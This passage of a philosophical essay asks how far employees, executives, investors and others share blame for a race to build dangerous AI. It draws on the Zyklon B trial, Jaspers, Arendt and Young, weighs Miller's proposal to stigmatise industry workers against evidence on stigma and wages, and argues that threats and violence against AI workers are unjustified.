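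They also use Alasdair MacIntyre's account of moral agency. In a 1999 essay, MacIntyre describes a railway official called J, who had learned that his job was to run trains on time and not to ask what they carried. During the war, the trains carried munitions, and Jews on their way to extermination camps. J later said truthfully that he hadn't known. MacIntyre holds him responsible anyway, because J had accepted a role that kept him from asking. MacIntyre also thinks people find it hard to question their roles unless they can discuss their choices with others who will challenge them.

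Griffin and colleagues find this missing in AI. The developers in their sources saw themselves as responsible for more than their assigned tasks, but they had no strong professional community to examine their choices, and their workplaces often made it hard to act on their principles. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* adds that developers are usually far from the people their systems affect, so they miss cues that would remind a doctor or teacher of their responsibilities.

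Griffin and colleagues recommend giving developers' moral agency a larger place in debates about AI ethics. In *AI's moral architects*, from Maastricht University, Griffin argues for treating developers as professionals who make moral decisions with their code. She thinks a robot apocalypse is not near, so her case for holding developers responsible doesn't depend on the danger that worries Hubinger.

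The study can't show how common these excuses are at the leading companies. Developers who agree to an interview about ethics have probably thought about it more than most, and few of them are likely to have worked on the most powerful models. The lack of a community is also a weaker excuse for the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, since they have evidently found colleagues to discuss these questions with.

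### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that sold Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The SS used it to murder most of the roughly 1.1 million people who died at Auschwitz. *The Zyklon B Case*, a report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, describes the trial of the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch; his deputy, Karl Weinbacher; and its senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecutor charged them with supplying the gas while knowing that the SS would use it to kill people in concentration camps.

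Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a product with legitimate uses is not a crime. The Judge Advocate, who advised the court, told it to be sure of three facts: that the SS had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused had known it was for killing people. The case against each man therefore depended largely on what he knew.

A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in 1942 he had found one of Tesch's travel reports in the firm's files. In it, Sehm said, Tesch wrote that army leaders had told him that burying the many Jews they had shot was becoming unhygienic. Tesch had suggested killing people with the gas in a closed room, as his firm killed vermin, and had offered to train the SS. Sehm made a note of this but burned it the next day on a friend's advice. Two stenographers also said that Tesch had known the gas could kill people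 or was doing so, but Tesch denied all of these claims.

There was no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew. But he ran the firm for about 200 days a year while Tesch was travelling, and he earned a commission on its profits. In a statement published by The National Archives, Tesch said that all incoming orders passed through Weinbacher's hands. The prosecutor argued that a competent manager in his position must have known why Auschwitz needed so much gas, nearly two tons a month by early 1944. Weinbacher's lawyer replied that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the quantities would not have looked suspicious.

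He also protested that Weinbacher was only an employee, like Sehm and one of the stenographers, who had not been charged even though they said they had known. This was a fair point, but it overlooked that Weinbacher could have refused the orders, while a bookkeeper like Sehm could only record the sales.

The Judge Advocate made the same distinction in Drosihn's case. Drosihn inspected delousing chambers, including some in concentration camps, and said he had told Tesch about things he saw there that offended human dignity. But he had no part in the firm's sales. The Judge Advocate asked whether there was any evidence that he could have influenced or prevented the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he couldn't, knowing how the SS used the gas would not make him guilty.

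The court acquitted Drosihn but convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, despite pleas that the SS would have managed without Tesch and that Weinbacher would have faced the Gestapo if he had refused. The British hanged both men. The court gave no reasons, so we don't know whether it acquitted Drosihn because he lacked power or because it wasn't sure what he knew.

### Where law and morality part

The Judge Advocate's test is sensible for a criminal court, because a state shouldn't punish people for crimes they had no power to affect. But it is too lenient as a moral rule. Suppose Drosihn did know. He could still have stopped working for a firm that supplied mass murderers, or at least tried to get a transfer. Staying might deserve some blame even if his leaving would have saved nobody, though living under a violent dictatorship would be a partial excuse. According to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017),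 he had taught courses for the SS, which he denied at the trial, and he returned to the firm afterwards as a partner, although by then he certainly knew what its gas had done.

Legal and moral guilt also differed in the case of Gerhard Peters, another supplier of Zyklon B, whom a German court later acquitted. JTA's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted* reports that the judge said the court could once have convicted him as an accessory to attempted murder, but since 1953 German law had no longer punished people for taking part in unsuccessful killings. Peters said he had only wanted "to make possible a more humane method of killing". Like the gentler camp guard, he was asking for credit for making an atrocity slightly less cruel.

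### Directors, research leads and junior engineers

Tesch knowingly supplied murderers, and nobody at an AI company is accused of anything like that. The trial is still useful for comparing people in the same company, because the court considered what each man knew and could have changed.

An AI company's chief executive and directors are in Tesch's position. They can read every risk report and order a delay. Tesch's lawyer said his client was too busy to know what individual customers bought, and a director who is too busy to read about the dangers of the company's main product has an equally poor excuse. Some directors have less power than their title suggests, as OpenAI's board discovered, but they are still to blame if they never try to use what power they have.

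Research leads resemble Weinbacher. They see test results before almost anyone else, decide which experiments to run and often own shares. They can't always overrule the chief executive, but they are so hard to replace that the chief executive has to take their objections seriously. On Collins and de Haan's account, this influence makes them answerable for part of what their teams do and sometimes part of what the executives do.

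A junior engineer such as Maya has no more power over a release than Drosihn had over sales to Auschwitz, so it would be unfair to blame her for the decision to race. But the Judge Advocate's test doesn't clear her completely. Drosihn could have kept fumigating ships in Hamburg if the firm had never sold gas to the SS. Maya helps build the dangerous product, so she is more like someone who packed the gas tins knowing where they were going. She can also resign without fear of the Gestapo.

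### Responsibility beyond the company

Tesch's firm arranged orders for Zyklon B, but another company made the gas and sent it straight to the customer. AI companies also depend on many outsiders, some of whom have more power over the AI race than most employees.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023. An investor that large can ask for safety measures before it pays. A teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares in Microsoft has almost no influence and may not know she is an investor. Microsoft's directors are therefore much more responsible than the teacher, and probably more responsible than Maya.

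Donors can have influence too. In 2017, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the funder, joined OpenAI's board. The aim was to make the company safer. Safety researchers give the same defence for staying, and both defences depend on whether their influence does more good than their support does harm.

The Dutch supplier ASML has long been the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its managers could slow the whole industry by selling fewer of them. Chips have innocent uses, as the gas did. That doesn't settle whether a supplier is to blame, but it makes what the supplier knows important. A supplier who sells to thousands of firms knows less about each buyer's plans than one who helps design a computing cluster for a particular training run.

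Customers also differ in how much influence they have. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI can demand to see the safety tests, whereas someone paying $20 a month can do little more than cancel. A subscriber who believes the companies are risking everyone's lives has a reason to cancel, but the money she withholds matters much less than a researcher's work.

Governments have the most power, since only they can make every company in their territory slow down. The Dutch government, for instance, has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Officials who understand the danger and do nothing may be as much to blame as the executives. They can't use the excuse that a rival company would take over, though they can still say that a rival country would.

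Ordinary citizens are harder to blame for their government's inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jan Narveson thinks people are more responsible for a group's conduct if they were free to join it and are free to leave. Few citizens chose their country, and most would find it hard to emigrate. AI researchers, by contrast, chose their employer and can leave.

### Jaspers, Arendt and Young

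It may seem unfair to single out employees when so many people are involved. Germans faced a similar question about their own guilt after the Second World War. The philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had lost his professorship under the Nazis because his wife was Jewish, answered it in *The Question of German Guilt* (1946) by distinguishing four kinds of guilt.

| Kind of guilt | What it is for | Who judges | Whom it would cover in AI |
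|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking the law | A court | Only people whose work is illegal |
| Political | What one's state does | In Germany's case, the victors | All citizens of countries that allow the race |
| Moral | One's own actions, even under orders | One's conscience and friends | Employees, executives and others who knowingly help |
| Metaphysical | Failing to do everything possible against a wrong one knows about | God | Everyone who knows about the danger |

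Jaspers treated political guilt as a liability, such as a duty to pay reparations, that a citizen could have without having done anything wrong. Metaphysical guilt, the most demanding kind, rests on the idea that all human beings owe one another solidarity, so someone who survives while others are murdered in front of him may feel guilty for being alive. This feeling can move people to act, but it gives us no way to distinguish a head of pretraining from a nurse who has read about AI in the newspaper. Only moral guilt applies to employees in particular, and it depends on what each of them did.

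Hannah Arendt, who had been Jaspers's student, distrusted any wider use of the word "guilt". In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), a reply to Feinberg, she agreed with him that people can be responsible for things they haven't done, but not guilty of them. After the war, many Germans who had done nothing wrong declared that they were all guilty. Arendt thought this mainly helped the real culprits hide, because "where all are guilty, nobody is". The same could happen if everyone who has used a chatbot confessed to a share of the guilt for the AI race.

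Arendt thought people bear collective responsibility only as members of a group they can't choose to leave, such as a nation. She contrasted this with a business partnership, which a partner can dissolve. By this standard, AI employees aren't collectively responsible for what their companies do. But an employee who can leave is personally responsible for staying.

Iris Marion Young was less interested in guilt than in who should put things right. Her main example was sweatshops, where shoppers, brands, factory owners and governments all help sustain conditions that none of them fully controls. As Robin Zheng summarises it in *What is My Role in Changing the System?* (2018), Young's central claim is that everybody who contributes to an unjust structure is responsible for it. For Young, being responsible means working with others to change the structure. How much each person should do depends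 on their power, their privileges, their interest in change and their ability to act with others.

On Young's account, customers and investors are responsible too, but AI employees are expected to do more because they are well paid, executives listen to them, and they can reach thousands of colleagues through internal messages. Zheng thinks this account leaves important problems unsolved and proposes instead that people are responsible through their social roles. A researcher would then start with what she can change in that role. For example, she could refuse to join a project until someone has tested its dangers.

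Young didn't want people to spend their time blaming one another for the past. But in a foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that if someone ought to help change an unjust structure this year and does nothing, then by next year she has failed in a duty, and it is hard to see why nobody may blame her for it. By this argument, an AI employee who says for ten years that everyone should work together to slow the race, but never joins in, is open to blame.

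## What blaming employees does, and who may do it

Even if Maya has no adequate excuse and so deserves blame, some people might not have the right to blame her. A man who cheats on his wife deserves blame, but it would sound absurd coming from a friend who is also having an affair. Philosophers say that the friend lacks standing, meaning the right to blame someone. Whether he really lacks it depends partly on what people are doing when they blame each other.

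### Resentment, distance and protest

P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) ties blame to emotions. We expect some goodwill from other people, and we resent those who don't show it to us. If they mistreat somebody else, we feel indignation. Strawson contrasts these reactions with an "objective attitude", in which we see a person as a problem to manage, the way a nurse may see a confused patient. An engineer won't enjoy a stranger's resentment, but the stranger is treating her as an adult who could have acted better.

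T. M. Scanlon thinks blame doesn't require anger. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he argues that to blame someone is to judge that her attitudes have damaged her relationship with other people, and to change one's attitude to her accordingly. If a friend mocks you behind your back, you may stop confiding in him without resenting him. Scanlon thinks even strangers have a basic moral relationship, so a farmer in Malawi who has never met Maya can blame her.

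Michael McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012) compares blame to a turn in a conversation. For example, one person tells an offensive joke, another protests, and the first apologises, explains or defends herself. Coxon's questions to his former colleagues and Hubinger's reply fit this pattern.

These accounts suggest different responses to a cousin who works at OpenAI. On Strawson's account, blaming her means being angry with her. On Scanlon's, it may mean no longer trusting her judgment. On McKenna's, it means telling her what is wrong with her job and expecting an answer. The critic's standing to blame matters most on McKenna's account, because the cousin can reasonably ask why she owes this particular critic an answer.

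### Critics who are involved themselves

R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites lose their standing to blame others. Someone who blames others commits himself to examining his own conduct by the same standard. The hypocrite exposes other people to disapproval while protecting himself from it, as if his feelings mattered more than theirs. Wallace thinks this violates the equality of persons, which is part of what makes moral criticism legitimate.

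G. A. Cohen (2006) added that people can lose the standing to condemn a wrong by being involved in it. A manager who orders a clerk to falsify the accounts has no standing to condemn him for it, even if she has never falsified any herself.

Macalester Bell (2013) rejects this whole way of thinking. Bell accepts that hypocrisy is a fault, but denies that it takes away anyone's right to criticise. By blaming someone, a hypocrite can still warn other people, teach the wrongdoer something and stand up for the victims. A mother who smokes, for example, may be right to tell her son off for smoking.

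Wallace is right that someone blamed by a hypocrite has a fair complaint, but the complaint is only about the critic. If Maya learns that the man denouncing her owns shares in Anthropic, her work is still just as dangerous. She may refuse to discuss it with him, but she still owes an answer to people who have no such stake. She also can't tell them to mind their own business, since she may be risking their lives.

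Paying $20 a month for a chatbot hardly disqualifies someone from blaming a head of pretraining, just as a shoplifter may be sincerely appalled by an armed robbery. But the same subscriber has weak standing to blame the company's cook, who may contribute no more to the AI race than he does. A large investor is more like Cohen's manager, because the staff are working partly to make her richer.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He had set up a rival company, xAI, earlier that month. OpenAI's engineers could reasonably wonder whether he wanted everyone to pause or just wanted time to catch up, but that was no reason to ignore the arguments in the letter, which thousands of other people had also signed.

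Critics can recover much of their standing by blaming themselves as well. Wilberforce opened his 1789 speech by saying that he didn't mean to accuse anyone, and that he shared the shame with all of Parliament for allowing the slave trade. "We are all guilty", he said. Coxon could blame his former colleagues more credibly if he admitted that his own three years of pretraining work had been wrong, and even more credibly if he also sold his OpenAI shares.

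### Miller's proposal

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, was the commenter who wanted people to stigmatise the AI industry's workers as evil. He had made a similar case in 2023, in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can.) He argued that if AI research became as shameful as white nationalism, researchers sensitive to social pressure would largely abandon it. In September 2025 he made his case to conservatives in Washington in a talk called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", which he describes in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*.

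Put together, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The companies are recklessly risking everyone's lives.
2. People morally judge other people, not abstract forces such as "the race". They won't believe a warning from someone who stays friendly with those creating the danger.
3. Laws work badly without stigma, because officials won't use force against offenders unless they think the offence is wicked.
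4. Ten years of polite persuasion, and of well-meaning people joining the companies, have failed to slow them down.
5. So critics should shame and ostracise the people who lead, fund, defend or work in the industry.

Miller hopes to make jobs at frontier AI companies embarrassing, so that the companies lose talent and money. His targets include safety staff, whose work he regards as public relations. He would forgive anyone who leaves, tells the public what they have seen, and joins the campaign against superintelligence.

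The second step is doubtful. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, and many Americans believed him although he didn't denounce anyone who worked in tobacco. Miller also credits stigma with almost every successful moral movement, including the one against slavery. But Wilberforce told the Commons that he believed Liverpool's slave merchants were men of humanity. One of Miller's readers added that the suffragette Constance Lytton described policemen and prison guards as good people and blamed their leaders. Miller could answer that the slave trade continued for another eighteen years after Wilberforce's polite speech.

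Tobacco is one of the industries Miller has in mind, and it gives more support to the third step. Between 1965 and 2022, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% to under 12%. Taxes, warnings and bans on smoking indoors caused much of the decline, which no one attributes to tobacco companies struggling to hire chemists. These measures were easier to pass once smoking had become disreputable.

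### What his critics say

Some of Miller's critics agree with him about the danger. One retold a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of hooligans who torment him. His wife, Beruriah, corrects him because, according to scripture, sins should cease, not sinners. The critic thought it fair to tell a researcher that her work is evil, but not that she is. Another worried about being wrong, since an apology would not be enough after persuading a community to shun an innocent person.

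Miller's description fits some employees much worse than others. If Drake Thomas is right, most employees don't expect the harm that their critics fear, so they may be careless or biased but they aren't knowingly betraying humanity. The title of one online discussion of Miller's talk, *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, shows how many people the stigma could cover. A participant objected that it would demonise much of the AI safety community. Others would accept a stigma only on those responsible for building the systems. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* makes a similar request on behalf of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. It defends those who do safety work at the companies, not those who do capabilities work.

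Denouncing people can also drive away those who might help. An alignment researcher at OpenAI joined the discussion of Miller's proposal after someone brought up Adolf Eichmann. He wrote that the Nazis had murdered much of his extended family, that he took the risk from AI very seriously, and that such comparisons didn't make him want to talk to the people making them.

Richard Ngo had given a broader warning in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. He imagined two futures for people who worry about AI. In one, they understand the newest models better than anyone, so talented young researchers seek them out, and governments can call on many competent experts when the public demands regulation. In the other, they become more like environmentalists, reaching more people but alienating the best researchers. They oppose useful safety work, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power, and end up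 with badly drafted rules. He said someone had already called a friend of his "worse than Hitler".

Ngo admitted that he was exaggerating, and his job gave him a stake in the question. One reader replied that the experts could just as easily make slow progress while intensifying the race, and a broad movement could win strong laws and huge sums for safety, as environmentalists had for clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at this, but thought alignment research was much harder to speed up with money.

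The *Pacing the Frontier* letter supports Ngo on one point, since a campaign that shunned every employee who signed it would have lost some of its most credible allies. But the letter doesn't show that critics should have been gentler, because public anger may have been one reason employees signed.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 blog post, argues that people who see each other as enemies stop looking for agreements that would suit both sides, which makes a catastrophe more likely. One reader replied that compromise is impossible with people who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity. That is a reason to stop them, but critics can try to do so without telling employees that they are beyond persuasion, since employees who believe this have less reason to listen.

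### What stigma costs a company

Some evidence suggests that stigma makes hiring harder. According to *Want to work for a pariah industry* (2020), a recruiter said in 1994 that if he told ten qualified candidates the employer was a tobacco company, five might not want the job. A former employee said having to defend the industry at every dinner party had become tiring. *The problem with selling a lethal product* quotes two American tobacco companies, Altria and Lorillard, warning investors that they might struggle to attract good people. Companies tend to warn investors of every risk they can think of, so the recruiter's guess may be better evidence.

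Companies can respond by paying more. *Social stigma and executive compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) found that executives at American alcohol, gambling and tobacco companies earned about $279,000 more than other executives, after allowing for differences such as skill and job security. That was 24% of the average pay in the sample. The premium was largest in tobacco, and it was larger for tobacco companies based in states that spent more on preventing smoking. In the arms industry, the premium rose after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. This suggests that the extra pay is at least partly compensation for stigma.

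The executives' careers did suffer for it. Chief executives in these industries held 14% fewer seats on other companies' boards, and 35% fewer if they worked in tobacco. For executives who left, the odds of finding a new job within five years were 68% lower than for executives elsewhere.

Chen, Shen and Wang (2023), in *The price of reputation*, also found higher pay in the same three industries, and that it rose faster when the company did well. If stigma had this effect in AI, it would give executives an even stronger reason to race. But Osiichuk (2022), in *Are there any negative career consequences for executives and directors*, found neither higher executive pay nor damaged careers at such companies in 21 European Union countries. Perhaps Europeans disapprove less of alcohol, gambling and tobacco.

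Higher wages alone would be a small obstacle for an AI company. If it spends five times as much on computing as on staff, a 15% rise in pay increases its total costs by only 2.5%. Miller's proposal therefore depends on whether people refuse the work and who they are.

### Who still takes the job

Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that opera singers earned a great deal partly because the public looked down on them. He thought their pay would fall if the prejudice faded, since more people would take up singing. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested this idea by asking people in Switzerland how immoral they found various industries and comparing the answers with wages. After allowing for workers' age, experience and other differences, they found that industries rated one standard deviation more immoral (a typical gap between industries) paid 7% to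 15% more.

Industries differ in many ways, so Schneider and colleagues also created small labour markets in a laboratory. They first let each participant earn extra money by lying about the roll of a die, at the risk of harming someone else. This gave them a rough measure of who was scrupulous.

In the first experiment, 240 people competed for jobs advising a client on which of ten options to choose. Some competed for jobs recommending a good option, and others for jobs recommending the only bad one, which cost the client money and reduced a donation for treating children with malaria. Everyone could see photographs of the people who had taken the work. On average, the harmful job paid 2.58 Swiss francs more per round than the harmless one, and the gap grew over the rounds. Markets for the harmful job also filled about 1.2 fewer positions per round.

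The second experiment, with 354 people, comes closer to the dilemma of a safety researcher. The harmful job was to spread a false statement about gun violence and move donations from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun control. If too few participants wanted the work, a computer did it, so refusing did not prevent the harm. But a worker could give up 0.20 francs to reduce the net harm from 1.20 francs to 0.80. Scrupulous people applied less often than the others, even though a scrupulous person who cared only about results should have wanted the job.

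| | Scrupulous participants | Less scrupulous participants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the harmful job, first experiment | 61.6% | 90.6% |
| Applied for the harmful job, second experiment | 79.4% | 96.8% |
| Applied for a beneficial job, second experiment | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| Paid to do more good or less harm once hired, second experiment | 40% | 16% |

The last row supports Miller's critics, because the people who stayed away were the ones most likely to have reduced the harm. Another result seems to count against the critics, since workers paid for the more moral option in about 34% of harmful jobs but only 17% of beneficial ones. Schneider and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that the harmful job's higher wages made generosity easier to afford, or that people wanted to make up for taking it. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for wages.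 The result also compares two kinds of job, so it doesn't show that an industry behaves better after its scrupulous workers leave.

As a rough calculation, suppose stigma reduces the scrupulous share of a workforce from a half to a quarter. At the rates in the table, the share of harmful jobs that workers do in the kinder way falls from 28% to 22%, and the average harm per job rises by about 2%. Stigma would then do good overall if it reduced the amount of work by more than about 2%. If the kinder way removed all the harm instead of a third of it, the reduction would have to be more than about 8%.

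Because good AI researchers are scarce, a strong stigma might well reduce capabilities work by more than that. But the calculation assumes that a scrupulous worker can at best cancel the harm of her own job. A safety researcher may find a fault that endangers everyone, so losing her could do far more harm. The evidence therefore counts against Miller's plan to shame safety staff along with everyone else, but leaves a reasonable case for a stigma on capabilities work.

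A stigma that narrow would be hard to maintain. In both experiments, participants could see who had taken the harmful job, but in the second they couldn't see who had paid to reduce the harm. Guests at a dinner party likewise know where Maya works, but probably not what she does there. Critics who want to spare safety researchers would have to ask people what they do before judging them. They could also focus on executives and research leads, whose roles are public and who usually deserve more blame.

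The higher pay that stigma brings also goes to the people who mind the stigma least, although many of them would have taken the job for less. Some industries thrive despite stigma, as one of Miller's readers pointed out about pornography.

### Threats and violence

On 10 April 2026, someone firebombed Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the accused is a man from Texas. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that more became known about the man's mental health in July, when the case had not yet reached a preliminary hearing. In the introduction to a podcast interview, Qureshi (2026) also mentions shots at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

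Even someone who thinks Altman deserves severe blame has no justification for such attacks. Blame can end a friendship or our trust in someone, but Scanlon holds that people who have done terrible things keep their basic rights, including the right not to be hurt or killed.

Whether you may harm someone in self-defence is a separate question from whether they are to blame. Jeff McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car swerves towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may harm the driver if that is the only way to survive, though the driver has done nothing blameworthy. A man who tried to poison his neighbour last year is to blame, but she can't claim self-defence if she attacks him today. Harming someone in self-defence is justified only if it is necessary to stop a threat and the harm is proportionate.

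Attacking people who work in AI fails this test. The company would replace an injured engineer or executive and carry on, and the attack would discredit everyone trying to slow the race by lawful means. It could also kill children or neighbours. The attacker, like Scott Alexander's would-be assassin, might also be mistaken. Threats are wrong for similar reasons. They also defeat the purpose of blame as McKenna understands it, because a frightened person may say whatever will make the threats stop.

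Online abuse can do serious harm even without threats. If a thousand strangers each send Maya one cruel message, each can say that his own made little difference, as Parfit's torturers could. Someone who wants to tell her that her work is wrong should therefore consider how many others have already done so, and whether he would use the same words if he were the only one.
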